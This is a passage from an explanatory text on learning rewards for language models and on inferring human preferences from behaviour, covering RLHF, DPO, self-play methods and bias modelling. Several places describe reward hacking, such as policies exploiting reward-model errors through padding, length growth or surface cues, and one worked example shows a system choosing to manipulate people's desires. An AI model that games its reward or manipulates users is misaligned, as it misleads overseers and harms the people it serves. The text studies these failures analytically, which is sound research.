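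OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), made this sequence well known. Its training used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. People ranked four to nine responses to each reward-model prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Demonstrations used fewer prompts than comparisons, and Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations typically cost more to collect.

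### What the KL penalty protects

In the last stage, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_SFT(y | x) ).

The second term is the penalty that kept SPiRL's robot close to its skill prior, with the SFT model as the prior and λ as the strength. The best policy therefore has the same form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ ).

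If the SFT model gave every response the same probability, this would be the noisy-choice model with a rationality coefficient of 1/λ.

The penalty limits the damage from errors in the reward model. Suppose the SFT model writes a padded, repetitive answer 1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores it 3 points above every other answer. The new policy writes the padded answer 3% of the time with λ = 3, 17% with λ = 1 and 80% with λ = 0.5. The reward model is most likely to make such errors on text unlike anything people compared, and the penalty discourages the new policy from writing such text.

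The penalty also preserves abilities that the comparisons never tested. If people compared only the politeness of emails, the reward model would provide little information about spelling or arithmetic, and without a penalty the policy could lose both. VPT's Minecraft agent seemed to lose skills this way when it trained without a penalty. Like a skill prior, the penalty also makes good but unusual answers less likely.

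### A recent recipe

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) documented a newer version of the sequence when it released Olmo 3 in November 2025. After SFT, Ai2 applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where programs check answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. Ai2 produced many of the comparisons for DPO without human judges, by pairing a response from a large model with one from a much smaller model and labelling the large model's response as better.

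DPO skips the separate reward model. It solves the formula for the best policy to get r, which equals λ · log(π/π_SFT) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula that term cancels, leaving

P(A preferred) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −λ [ log( π(A)/π_SFT(A) ) − log( π(B)/π_SFT(B) ) ] ) ).

Supervised learning can then adjust the policy until it predicts the recorded verdicts. This is simpler and needs less memory than reinforcement learning, but the loss depends only on the difference between A and B. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the SFT model writes A half the time, B half the time, and never C. After a comparison that favours A, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever B has zero probability and A has some, even if most of the probability has moved to C. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty could not move any probability to C. In a test they cite on Anthropic's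 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the response from reinforcement learning in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

Verifiable rewards show whether an answer is correct, which neither demonstrations nor comparisons do, but they don't measure its other qualities. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards, the model solved hard problems but mixed languages in its answers. For R1, DeepSeek combined these rewards with SFT and preference learning to improve the writing.

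### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the objective of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) matches that of IQ-Learn, which obtains a reward from a value function. Over a whole response, the value terms (V) in IQ-Learn's objective combine to leave Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ), the log-probability that SFT maximises.

The proof assumes that each token leads to exactly one next state, that there is no discounting, and that a finished response has a value of zero, all of which are natural for text. It also assumes no extra penalty on the size of the rewards. We have already seen that IQ-Learn without its penalty is behavioural cloning, so the equivalence is less surprising than it sounds. The reward is easy to obtain from a maximum-entropy policy because its log-probability, log π, is always one of the rewards that fit it. Li, Vu and colleagues also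 prove that the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the policy, but that proof requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, so it does not apply to the unpenalised case.

Log π_SFT makes a poor reward on its own. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total and the model learns to stop early. Li, Vu and colleagues subtract the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

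r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s).

A token whose probability rose from 40% to 60% during the second half of training gets a reward of log 1.5 = 0.41, and one whose probability fell from 60% to 40% gets −0.41. In one example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. When the researchers changed the 1.2 in a correct solution to 2.2, the wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens changed little.

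We can use the formula for the best policy to see what training on this reward does. If we treat whole responses as single choices and penalise divergence from the SFT model, the result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · ( π_SFT(y | x) / π_half(y | x) )^(1/λ).

Suppose there are two possible responses, and the probability of the first rose from 40% to 60% during the second half of SFT. With λ = 1, reinforcement learning raises it to 77%, moving the model further in the direction SFT was already taking it. This helps if the later changes were improvements, but it would also exaggerate a bad habit the model picked up late in SFT.

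Li, Vu and colleagues tested the method on four pre-trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 100,000 prompts and example responses for both stages. With GPT-4o as the judge, the new models beat the SFT models in 55% to 67% of comparisons across three sets of prompts. Without the halfway checkpoint in the reward, they won only 40% to 51%. For Gemma, giving the whole reward at the end of a response worked almost as well as giving it token by token, but for Mistral it produced a model slightly worse than the SFT model.

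*Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar reward but subtracts the pre-trained model's log-probability instead of the halfway checkpoint's. The reward therefore favours whatever became more likely over the whole of SFT. Reinforcement learning can also use new prompts that have no example responses, which is useful when prompts are plentiful and good answers are scarce.

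| Mistral-7B after | Average over four benchmarks | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 21.8 | 37.3 |
| SFT | 30.0 | 46.5 |
| Extended SFT | 24.2 | 29.0 |
| SFT, then Self-Rewarding PPO | 32.4 | 46.9 |

The extra SFT made results worse, so longer training alone does not explain the improvement. The gains were mostly in following instructions and in conversation, with almost none in mathematics. When Llama 3 was trained with the method, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions, answered with written reasoning, fell from 25.7% after SFT to 18.3%. Rewarding a model for sounding more like the fine-tuned model apparently doesn't make every kind of answer more accurate.

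### Ranking demonstrations above the model's own answers

A developer who has demonstrations but no comparisons can use the demonstrations to create them. SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning (2024), has the current model answer each prompt in the SFT dataset. It labels the demonstration as better than the model's answer and trains the model on the pair with a loss like DPO's. The improved model then generates new answers for the next round. DITTO (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a handful of demonstrations from one person. It also ranks the outputs of later versions of the model above those of earlier ones, which yields more pairs without more demonstrations.

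Ranking demonstrations above the model's answers is usually right at first, but it becomes wrong whenever the model's answer is at least as good as the demonstration. If an expert and the model both answer a question correctly in one sentence, the loss still favours the expert's answer. If the expert made a mistake, the model learns to prefer the mistake. LEOPARD has the same weakness because it ranks good demonstrations above all of the agent's behaviour. The learner may also tell demonstrations from model answers by a superficial feature. If every demonstration begins with "Certainly", a model can earn reward by putting that word before a bad answer.

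SPIN has had mixed results. In Li, Vu and colleagues' tests, it beat SFT in 51% to 59% of comparisons, but in Zhang, Qiu and colleagues' tests on Mistral, it averaged 28.3, below SFT's 30.0. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations scored from 1 to 10, Zeng and colleagues' SFT model scored 5.37. One round of SPIN raised this to 6.16, but a second lowered it to 3.29. An inverse reinforcement learning method that also ranked demonstrations above the model's answers reached 6.33 and then 6.60, so false rankings can't fully explain SPIN's collapse. The other method trained a separate reward model and then used it to train the language model, which may have made it more stable.

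R-AIRL, a method for reasoning problems, is meant to correct the false rankings. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a classifier on written solutions, as adversarial IRL does. The good examples are expert solutions and any of the model's own solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert's. The bad examples are the model's solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with errors inserted. Both groups contain text from both sources, so the classifier can't separate them just by who wrote each solution.

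The researchers compared three versions of the reward. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% of problems when the reward scored only the last token, 78.8% when it scored every fifteenth token and 38.4% when it scored every token. SFT on the expert solutions gave 70.1%. Detailed feedback can therefore greatly reduce accuracy when it is unreliable. Across three models and three benchmarks, the best version of R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine cases, but choosing the best version separately for each case overstates the method's performance. On the broader benchmark MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 scored 47.2% with SFT and at most 43.3% with R-AIRL.

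The learned reward was also useful after training. Using it to pick one of 16 solutions raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and it located the first faulty step with up to 86.1% accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as working without an outside verifier, but if the expert is right, checking each answer against the expert's works much like using an answer key. SFT uses the same answers but doesn't grade the model's own attempts. Part of R-AIRL's advantage may therefore come from this grading rather than from inferring what makes reasoning good. The version that scores only the last token also had strong results, which fits this explanation.

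### One reward from both sources

The usual sequence uses demonstrations to train the policy and comparisons to train the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, train one reward on both. They look for the reward r that maximises

w · log P(demonstrations | best policy for r) + log P(comparisons | r),

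where w sets the weight of the demonstrations, and the best policy includes a KL penalty. The method alternates between two steps. The policy practises under the current reward, and the reward model then raises its scores for demonstrations and preferred responses while lowering those for the policy's own outputs and rejected responses. For demonstrations, this is the maximum-entropy update, the demonstrators' average minus the learner's.

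The joint method can give a different result from training in stages. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and experts wrote A in 80 of 100 demonstrations, but A won only 2 of 10 comparisons. SFT gives A a probability of 80%. The reward model then scores B higher than A by log 4, and with λ = 1, reinforcement learning lowers A to 50%, so the ten comparisons cancel out the preference for A in the hundred demonstrations. With w = 1, the joint method counts each demonstration and each comparison as one observation and gives A a probability of (80 + 2) / (100 + 10), or about 75%.

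The joint answer is better if both sources reflect the same preference and the comparisons are merely noisy. If experts write long answers out of habit but prefer short ones when they read, the comparisons should get more weight, and the developer has to make that judgement when setting w.

In their larger experiment, Li, Zeng and colleagues combined 208,000 demonstrations with 61,100 comparisons to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the joint method did better than the staged one on a set of six benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues give figures for the reward models on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher:

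| Reward model trained on | Average | Reasoning | Difficult conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 71.2% | 69.2% | 56.6% |
| Comparisons and demonstrations | 72.6% | 76.8% | 55.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reasoning. The joint model also had more data, so the test doesn't show that demonstrations helped more than the same number of extra comparisons would have. An AI model wrote the demonstrations and GPT-4 supplied the verdicts, so these were not human data in the usual sense.

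In experiments with smaller models, the joint method beat the staged one at every ratio of demonstrations to comparisons the researchers tried. It also stayed closer to the SFT model. In simulated robot control, the joint method improved on a cloned policy that was already good, but the staged method did not.

### A reward with eight readable features

Most of these rewards come from large networks that nobody can interpret. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, which represents each response with only eight numbers. Two are another language model's scores for the response's helpfulness and harmlessness, one is its length, and the rest describe its topics. A simple classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own responses using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the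 classifier's output, as in GAIL.

GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The researchers used them to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already follow instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the results with those of the original model.

| Training method | Win rate from the original model | Win rate when added after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | – |
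| DPO, with demonstrations ranked above the model's responses | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Cloning was the best first step, and PARED improved on it. Its lead over DPO after SFT is uncertain because the confidence intervals of the two results overlap. Ranking demonstrations above the model's own responses did not help when training started from the original model but did help after SFT, so the starting point matters for this kind of comparison too.

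PARED's reward also draws on more than the demonstrations, because a 27-billion-parameter model supplies the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. When training started from the original model, using these scores without demonstrations worked just as well. When training started after SFT, the demonstrations did seem to help by showing how to balance the features. The exception was a Gemma model, which reached 75.9% with the plain scores after SFT but only 61.8% with PARED.

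The readable features were most useful when something went wrong. When the researchers fitted the classifier once and then froze it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and the win rate after SFT was only 58.1%. The classifier's coefficients showed why, as they gave longer responses higher scores. The KL penalty, applied throughout, didn't prevent the growth in length. Refitting the classifier on the model's latest responses kept the average near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate. Removing length from the features worked about as well, with win rates of 83.7% when the classifier was frozen and 84.6% when it was refitted, so a person who had spotted the problem in advance could have fixed it without refitting.

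### On-policy distillation

DAgger asks an expert what to do in the states that the learner reaches by mistake, which is tiring for a person but easy for another language model. *On-policy distillation* uses this fact. A smaller *student* model writes a response, and a stronger *teacher* model gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's text. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues developed the approach in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024). One common form minimises

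E[ Σⱼ KL( π_student(· | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) ) ],

where the student wrote the response y.

Suppose the student has just multiplied the overtime hours by 2.2 instead of 1.2. This situation might never arise in ordinary SFT, and correct example solutions don't show what to write next. The teacher might give a 90% probability to starting a correction and 10% to carrying on, while the student gives 10% and 90%. The divergence is then 1.76, and training makes the student more likely to start a correction.

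The direction of the divergence also matters. SFT minimises the divergence from the demonstrations to the model, which heavily penalises the model for giving low probability to anything the expert might write. A small model may therefore spread its probability over several styles and produce poor mixtures of them. Minimising the reverse divergence penalises a student model for writing text its teacher gives low probability, so the student can learn one style and write it well. Zeng and colleagues describe this as useful for imitating some aspects of the demonstrations and discarding others, though with some loss of variety.

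On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, whereas a reward model typically gives one score per response. But the student learns to imitate the teacher, including its faults. The teacher's feedback can also be unreliable after the student makes a strange mistake that the teacher would never have made. Someone still has to train the teacher, so the method passes on the results of human demonstrations and comparisons without replacing them.

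### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

In practice, learning a reward model from comparisons and then training a policy on it with reinforcement learning often works better than fitting the policy directly to the same comparisons with a method like DPO. This is puzzling because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods lead to the same best policy in the ideal case, if the policy and the reward model can represent equivalent sets of solutions.

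Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging is often simpler than doing. The cup robot's reward needs only two numbers, one for deliveries and one for rug steps, while its policy needs an action for every place in the room. A few comparisons may be enough to learn the simple reward, and practice then limits the search to policies that are good under it. If this explanation is right, practice should not help when judging is as hard as doing. In support of this, they found that practice stopped helping in a summarisation task when the summaries were only two words long.

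The experiments with demonstrations are harder to interpret. Li, Vu and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison with SFT, because both stages used the same prompts and responses. The advantage over SFT also held at different sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's choices are, so it didn't come only from more predictable text. But their reward comes from two versions of the full language model and is no simpler than the policy, so the gain probably comes more from exaggerating the changes made by SFT than from the ease of judging. PARED's reward is much simpler and fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation better, but it relies on another model's scores. R-AIRL grades the model's attempts against the expert's answers, and Self-Rewarding PPO uses extra prompts.

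Judges can also favour style over substance. After training with Self-Rewarding PPO, Mistral's win rate on the conversation benchmark AlpacaEval rose from 4.6% to 13.2%. After a correction for the advantage judges give longer answers, it rose only from 9.0% to 12.5%, less than half the uncorrected gain.

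## What can behaviour reveal about what people want?

The noisy-choice model allows for random mistakes, but people also act on false beliefs, follow habits and give in to temptation. Suppose someone carrying a cup across a room walks around the rug. They may want to keep the rug clean, think it is slippery, be used to avoiding a chair that once stood there, or be showing a robot which way to go. The recording would look the same in all four cases, but what the robot should do depends on the person's reason. It should stay off the rug if the person cares about the rug, but if they only fear slipping, a robot with rubber wheels can drive across.

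### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer if it assumed nothing about how people turn wants into actions. They call whatever does this a *planner*. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π:

p(R) = π.

The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. Even if the learner already knows the person's policy π, and so can predict what they will do in every state, it still has to split π into a planner and a reward. The data can't show which pair is right, because every pair that produces π fits perfectly.

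For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can return the same policy whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward. Each row of this table gives a possible explanation for why someone always walks around the rug when delivering the cup.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best route | Deliveries are good and rug steps are bad |
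| Chooses the worst route | Deliveries are bad and rug steps are good |
| Walks around the rug whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

The last two rows show that someone who greedily maximises R acts exactly like someone who greedily minimises −R. A similar equivalence holds for any planner p. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel.

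When the learner knows the behavioural model, watching people in several environments can reduce the ambiguity about their reward. It doesn't help when the model is unknown, because a person who chooses the worst route under a reversed reward behaves the same in every environment as a person who chooses the best route under the original reward.

A robot that acts on the wrong reward can do a lot of harm. The *regret* of a policy is how far its return falls below the best possible return under the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which says that for every policy π,

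max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

Suppose a robot chooses once between the rug and the detour, and each has a reward between −1 and 1. If it always picks the same route, its regret can be as high as 2, the maximum, because it may get −1 when it could have had 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret can still be as high as 1. Watching people first doesn't improve this guarantee unless the robot assumes something about how they plan.

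### Why a preference for simple explanations isn't enough

Someone who always chooses the worst route by their own standards seems a contrived explanation. Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones, so a learner might do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Their argument has four steps:

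1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. A few more lines of code can run its planner on its reward, which produces the policy. The policy is therefore not much more complex than this pair.
2. A few more lines can turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs, such as a planner that ignores the reward together with a reward of zero. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair.
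3. Reversing the signs of a planner and a reward also takes only a few lines. A sensible explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally complex.
4. A sensible explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

They prove the first three steps for programming languages in which these operations are short. The fourth is a conjecture that they support with examples. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's biases would have to include many such details.

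If the fourth step is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanation. Suppose a degenerate explanation takes 1,050 bits to describe and a sensible one takes 1,200, and every extra bit halves an explanation's plausibility. The degenerate explanation is then 2¹⁵⁰ times as plausible.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the results still hold if running time also counts towards complexity. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward's, doesn't help because every degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table, but a learner could still use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

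Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. This is a gap in the argument. Even ten extra bits for the minus signs would make the reversed explanation about 1,000 times less plausible, but in another language it might be the shorter one. A designer who picks a language because it favours sensible explanations has already decided what is sensible, so the answer still doesn't come from the data.

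Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what people plausibly want or what counts as acting well. They compare this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't, on their own, establish what ought to be.

### Where could the assumption come from?

People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, which a machine could perhaps use too. But they also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational. People's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions, so asking them directly doesn't fully settle what they want.

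A designer could also watch people do tasks whose goals are known. If we ask someone to fetch a toy from the middle of the rug and they take short, careful steps, they probably think the rug is slippery. The learner can then allow for this belief when it watches them deliver cups. This approach assumes the person wants to do what we asked, and that they plan the same way when nobody has set them a task.

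How a person reaches a decision is also evidence of what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from Bob. She may want money and think her cards are better than his. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If we could read her reasoning as a computer program, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. With a human brain, we would first have to work out what each part of the process represents.

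### Modelling temptation and false beliefs

If a designer knows which bias is likely, the learner can include it in the behavioural model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, where a reward after a delay d counts for

1 / (1 + k·d)

of its full value, and k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers the $110. When the 30 days have passed, they change their mind.

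In one example, a person is walking to a vegetarian café, and the shorter route passes a doughnut shop. A *naive* planner doesn't expect to be tempted and ends up in the doughnut shop, while a *sophisticated* planner takes the longer route to avoid it. The learner considers different preferences, beliefs, levels of impatience and amounts of random error, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations fit the person's behaviour.

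In one test, the person chose the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. A model without temptation inferred that they preferred doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, since the long detour suggested they were avoiding temptation. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% said the person preferred the café. With a reported margin of error of 7 percentage points, this is weak evidence that most people would choose that answer. The test also used human opinion as the standard, so it measured whether the model reasons like people, not whether either was right. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such methods.

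*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models people who plan well but are wrong about how the world works. It keeps the maximum-entropy equations, except that the next state comes from the dynamics the person believes in instead of the real ones. The learner first estimates these beliefs from tasks with known rewards. It needs several such tasks, because with only one it could explain every action by assuming the person thinks all buttons lead straight to the goal.

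In a simulation, the user had the controls mixed up, so pressing "left" might move them down. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL failed to learn the reward from this user's behaviour, but succeeded when it used the beliefs that the new method had estimated. A method that tried to learn the beliefs and the reward together did better than chance but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

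Twelve people also played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft at one of nine sites. They played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. When someone pressed a button, the system worked out where they expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players crashed less and landed successfully significantly more often. This supports the idea that people act on mistaken beliefs, but the researchers already knew the reward, so it doesn't show that the method can recover a real person's reward. Reddy and colleagues note that people might know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

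### Can a machine learn the bias from data?

Designers can't list every bias in advance, so *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner. The paper simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in grid worlds, including short-sighted, overconfident and impatient ones, with and without random errors. It tested two versions of the method, each with a different normative assumption. The first learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards of 1,000 others. The second had no known rewards. It started with an optimal planner and then adjusted it to fit the demonstrators.

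The table shows how much of the maximum reward a robot obtained when it planned with the inferred reward. The last column shows how often each method correctly predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions in new layouts.

| Method | Reward, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
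| Network that assumes noisy choices | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network that learns from known tasks | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that starts from optimal behaviour | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network without either assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planning calculation | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The network without either assumption predicted actions best, but its inferred reward was almost useless. It could fit the behaviour with the wrong combination of planner and reward, the failure Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The exact calculation predicted actions worst but inferred the most useful reward for this demonstrator. The prediction scores are hard to interpret because states often have several equally good actions, but they are clearly not a measure of whether the inferred reward is right.

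Learning the bias did better on average than assuming a fixed one, but Shah and colleagues judged that the neural planner's errors outweighed this benefit. Their results support that judgement for demonstrators who made no random errors. With a noisy but otherwise unbiased demonstrator, however, the exact calculation obtained only 8.7% of the maximum reward, while the network that learned from known tasks obtained 91.4%. All the demonstrators were simulated, and each kept the same bias in every task. Shah and colleagues call this consistency a strong assumption, since real people may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

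### When mistakes are informative

A biased person can reveal more about what they want than a perfectly rational one if the learner knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated a car that has to merge into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whether or not they cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The short-sighted driver's mistake therefore revealed that they cared a lot about speed.

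There were four possible rewards, so a learner could gain at most log 4 = 1.39 units of information. It gained 0.70 from the driver who planned three steps ahead, 0.56 from the one who planned five and only 0.004 from the one who planned seven. In smaller environments, seven of the eight kinds of bias that Chan and colleagues tested improved the learner's inferences for at least one strength of the bias.

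These gains disappear if the learner has the wrong model. When it treated biased people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person might walk to a small nearby reward because they never noticed a larger one further away. If they are modelled as having considered both, the learner will infer that the larger one can't be worth much more to them.

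In many cases, a learner that modelled the right kind of bias but with the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The worst-case theorems about discount rates show that this improvement can't be guaranteed, and real people have mixtures of biases that these simulations leave out.

Uncertainty about the facts can also make choices more revealing. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who choose between two actions without knowing which is right. Suppose someone must decide whether to throw away milk that may be sour. If they keep it when the chance that it's sour is 15% but throw it away when the chance is 20%, they apparently consider drinking sour milk between 4 and 5.7 times as bad as wasting good milk. If they always knew whether it was sour, we could learn nothing about this trade-off from their choices. The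 paper proves that more uncertain decisions make such preferences easier to identify, and that under suitable conditions this works even when people don't decide optimally.

### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about what else the person could have done, as with the joystick user's choppy path. If the person who goes around the rug uses a wheelchair that can't cross it, the detour isn't evidence that they care about the rug. A robot that assumes they could have crossed will treat every trip as evidence that they do care. If it starts with equal probabilities for no penalty and a penalty of 1 for each of two rug steps, ten trips will make it 99.7% sure of the penalty.

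*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

In simulated grid worlds with patches of lava, the median loss from such errors was zero for every type of error, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't change enough to alter its behaviour. But some individual losses were very large. The worst occurred when the person's real options only partly overlapped with those the robot assumed, and the best option was one the robot wrongly assumed the person had. The robot could then learn the opposite of what the person wanted.

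In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might if they thought "goal" meant the place they had to finish. The best such route crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It therefore wrongly took the crossing as evidence of the person's preferences, and behaved worse than if it had known their real options. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily detect one kind of error. If the person does something the robot thought was impossible, the robot's list of options must be wrong, and it should fall back on some safe behaviour.

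### Teaching is different from doing

A person who knows that a robot is watching may act differently to help it learn. Suppose the robot's owner is delivering a cup, and a plastic sheet covers the rug today, so walking across it is safe and saves 3 steps. The robot will make 100 trips after the sheet is gone, and each crossing would then do damage that the owner considers as bad as walking 2 extra steps. If walking around the rug today teaches the robot to avoid it, the owner takes 3 extra steps but prevents damage equivalent to 200.

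*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what it is. The paper shows that the best demonstration in this game can differ from what the person would do alone. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to demonstrate in a short-sighted way if this made their preferences clearer, though nobody in their study tried it.

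A robot can learn faster from a teacher if it knows that they are teaching, because it can also draw conclusions from what they chose not to show. But a robot that assumes it is being taught can misread someone who is just doing the task. If they absent-mindedly step on a corner of the rug, they might seem to be showing that the corner doesn't matter. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* from 2019, Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer when the robot doesn't know whether the person is teaching. They proved that taking behaviour literally is more robust to being wrong about this in games where both players share a reward, and their experiments with human data supported this.

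### What clicks and viewing time show

Most records of what people do online come from people who aren't trying to teach anything. Websites use these records to decide what to show next, so a mistake about what people want also changes what they see. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could correctly predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

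Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan analysed the online version of this problem in 2022. In their model, impulse can keep users watching when, on reflection, they would rather stop. Suppose each video takes time worth 2 to the viewer. One feed shows videos worth 3, and after each one the viewer has a 50% chance of continuing. They watch 2 videos on average and gain 2 × (3 − 2) = 2. A more tempting feed shows videos worth 1, with a 90% chance of continuing. The viewer watches 10 videos on average and loses 10 × (2 − 1) = 10. A system that learned only from viewing time would choose the second feed. More viewing can also be a good sign, since better videos can keep people watching too. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the effect on users depends on how the content changes.

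A 2025 study by Milli and colleagues compared what people engaged with on Twitter to what they said they preferred. Of the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in a timeline that showed the newest tweets first. Users did not say they preferred the political tweets the ranking had chosen. Ranking tweets by stated preference reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

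A system that learns what people want from their behaviour can also go wrong by influencing that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe manipulative advertisements that persuade people to buy a product, after which the system infers that they must like it. Suppose a system is 99% confident in its estimate of what someone wants and would get a reward of 10 for helping them get it. It could instead manipulate them into wanting something that is easy to supply. If it assigns a 1% probability to the new desire being genuine and worth 1,000, and manipulation still gets a reward of 8 by the original standard, the expected reward from manipulation is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 8 ≈ 17.9. The system would then choose manipulation, even though by its own estimate the new desire is almost certainly not genuine.

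### Do comparisons avoid these problems?

Suppose we show the rug owner two clips, one of a robot crossing the rug safely and one of it taking the detour. An owner who cares about the rug will choose the detour. One who took the detour only out of habit or fear of slipping will probably choose the crossing. A comparison can distinguish between explanations that all fit the demonstration.

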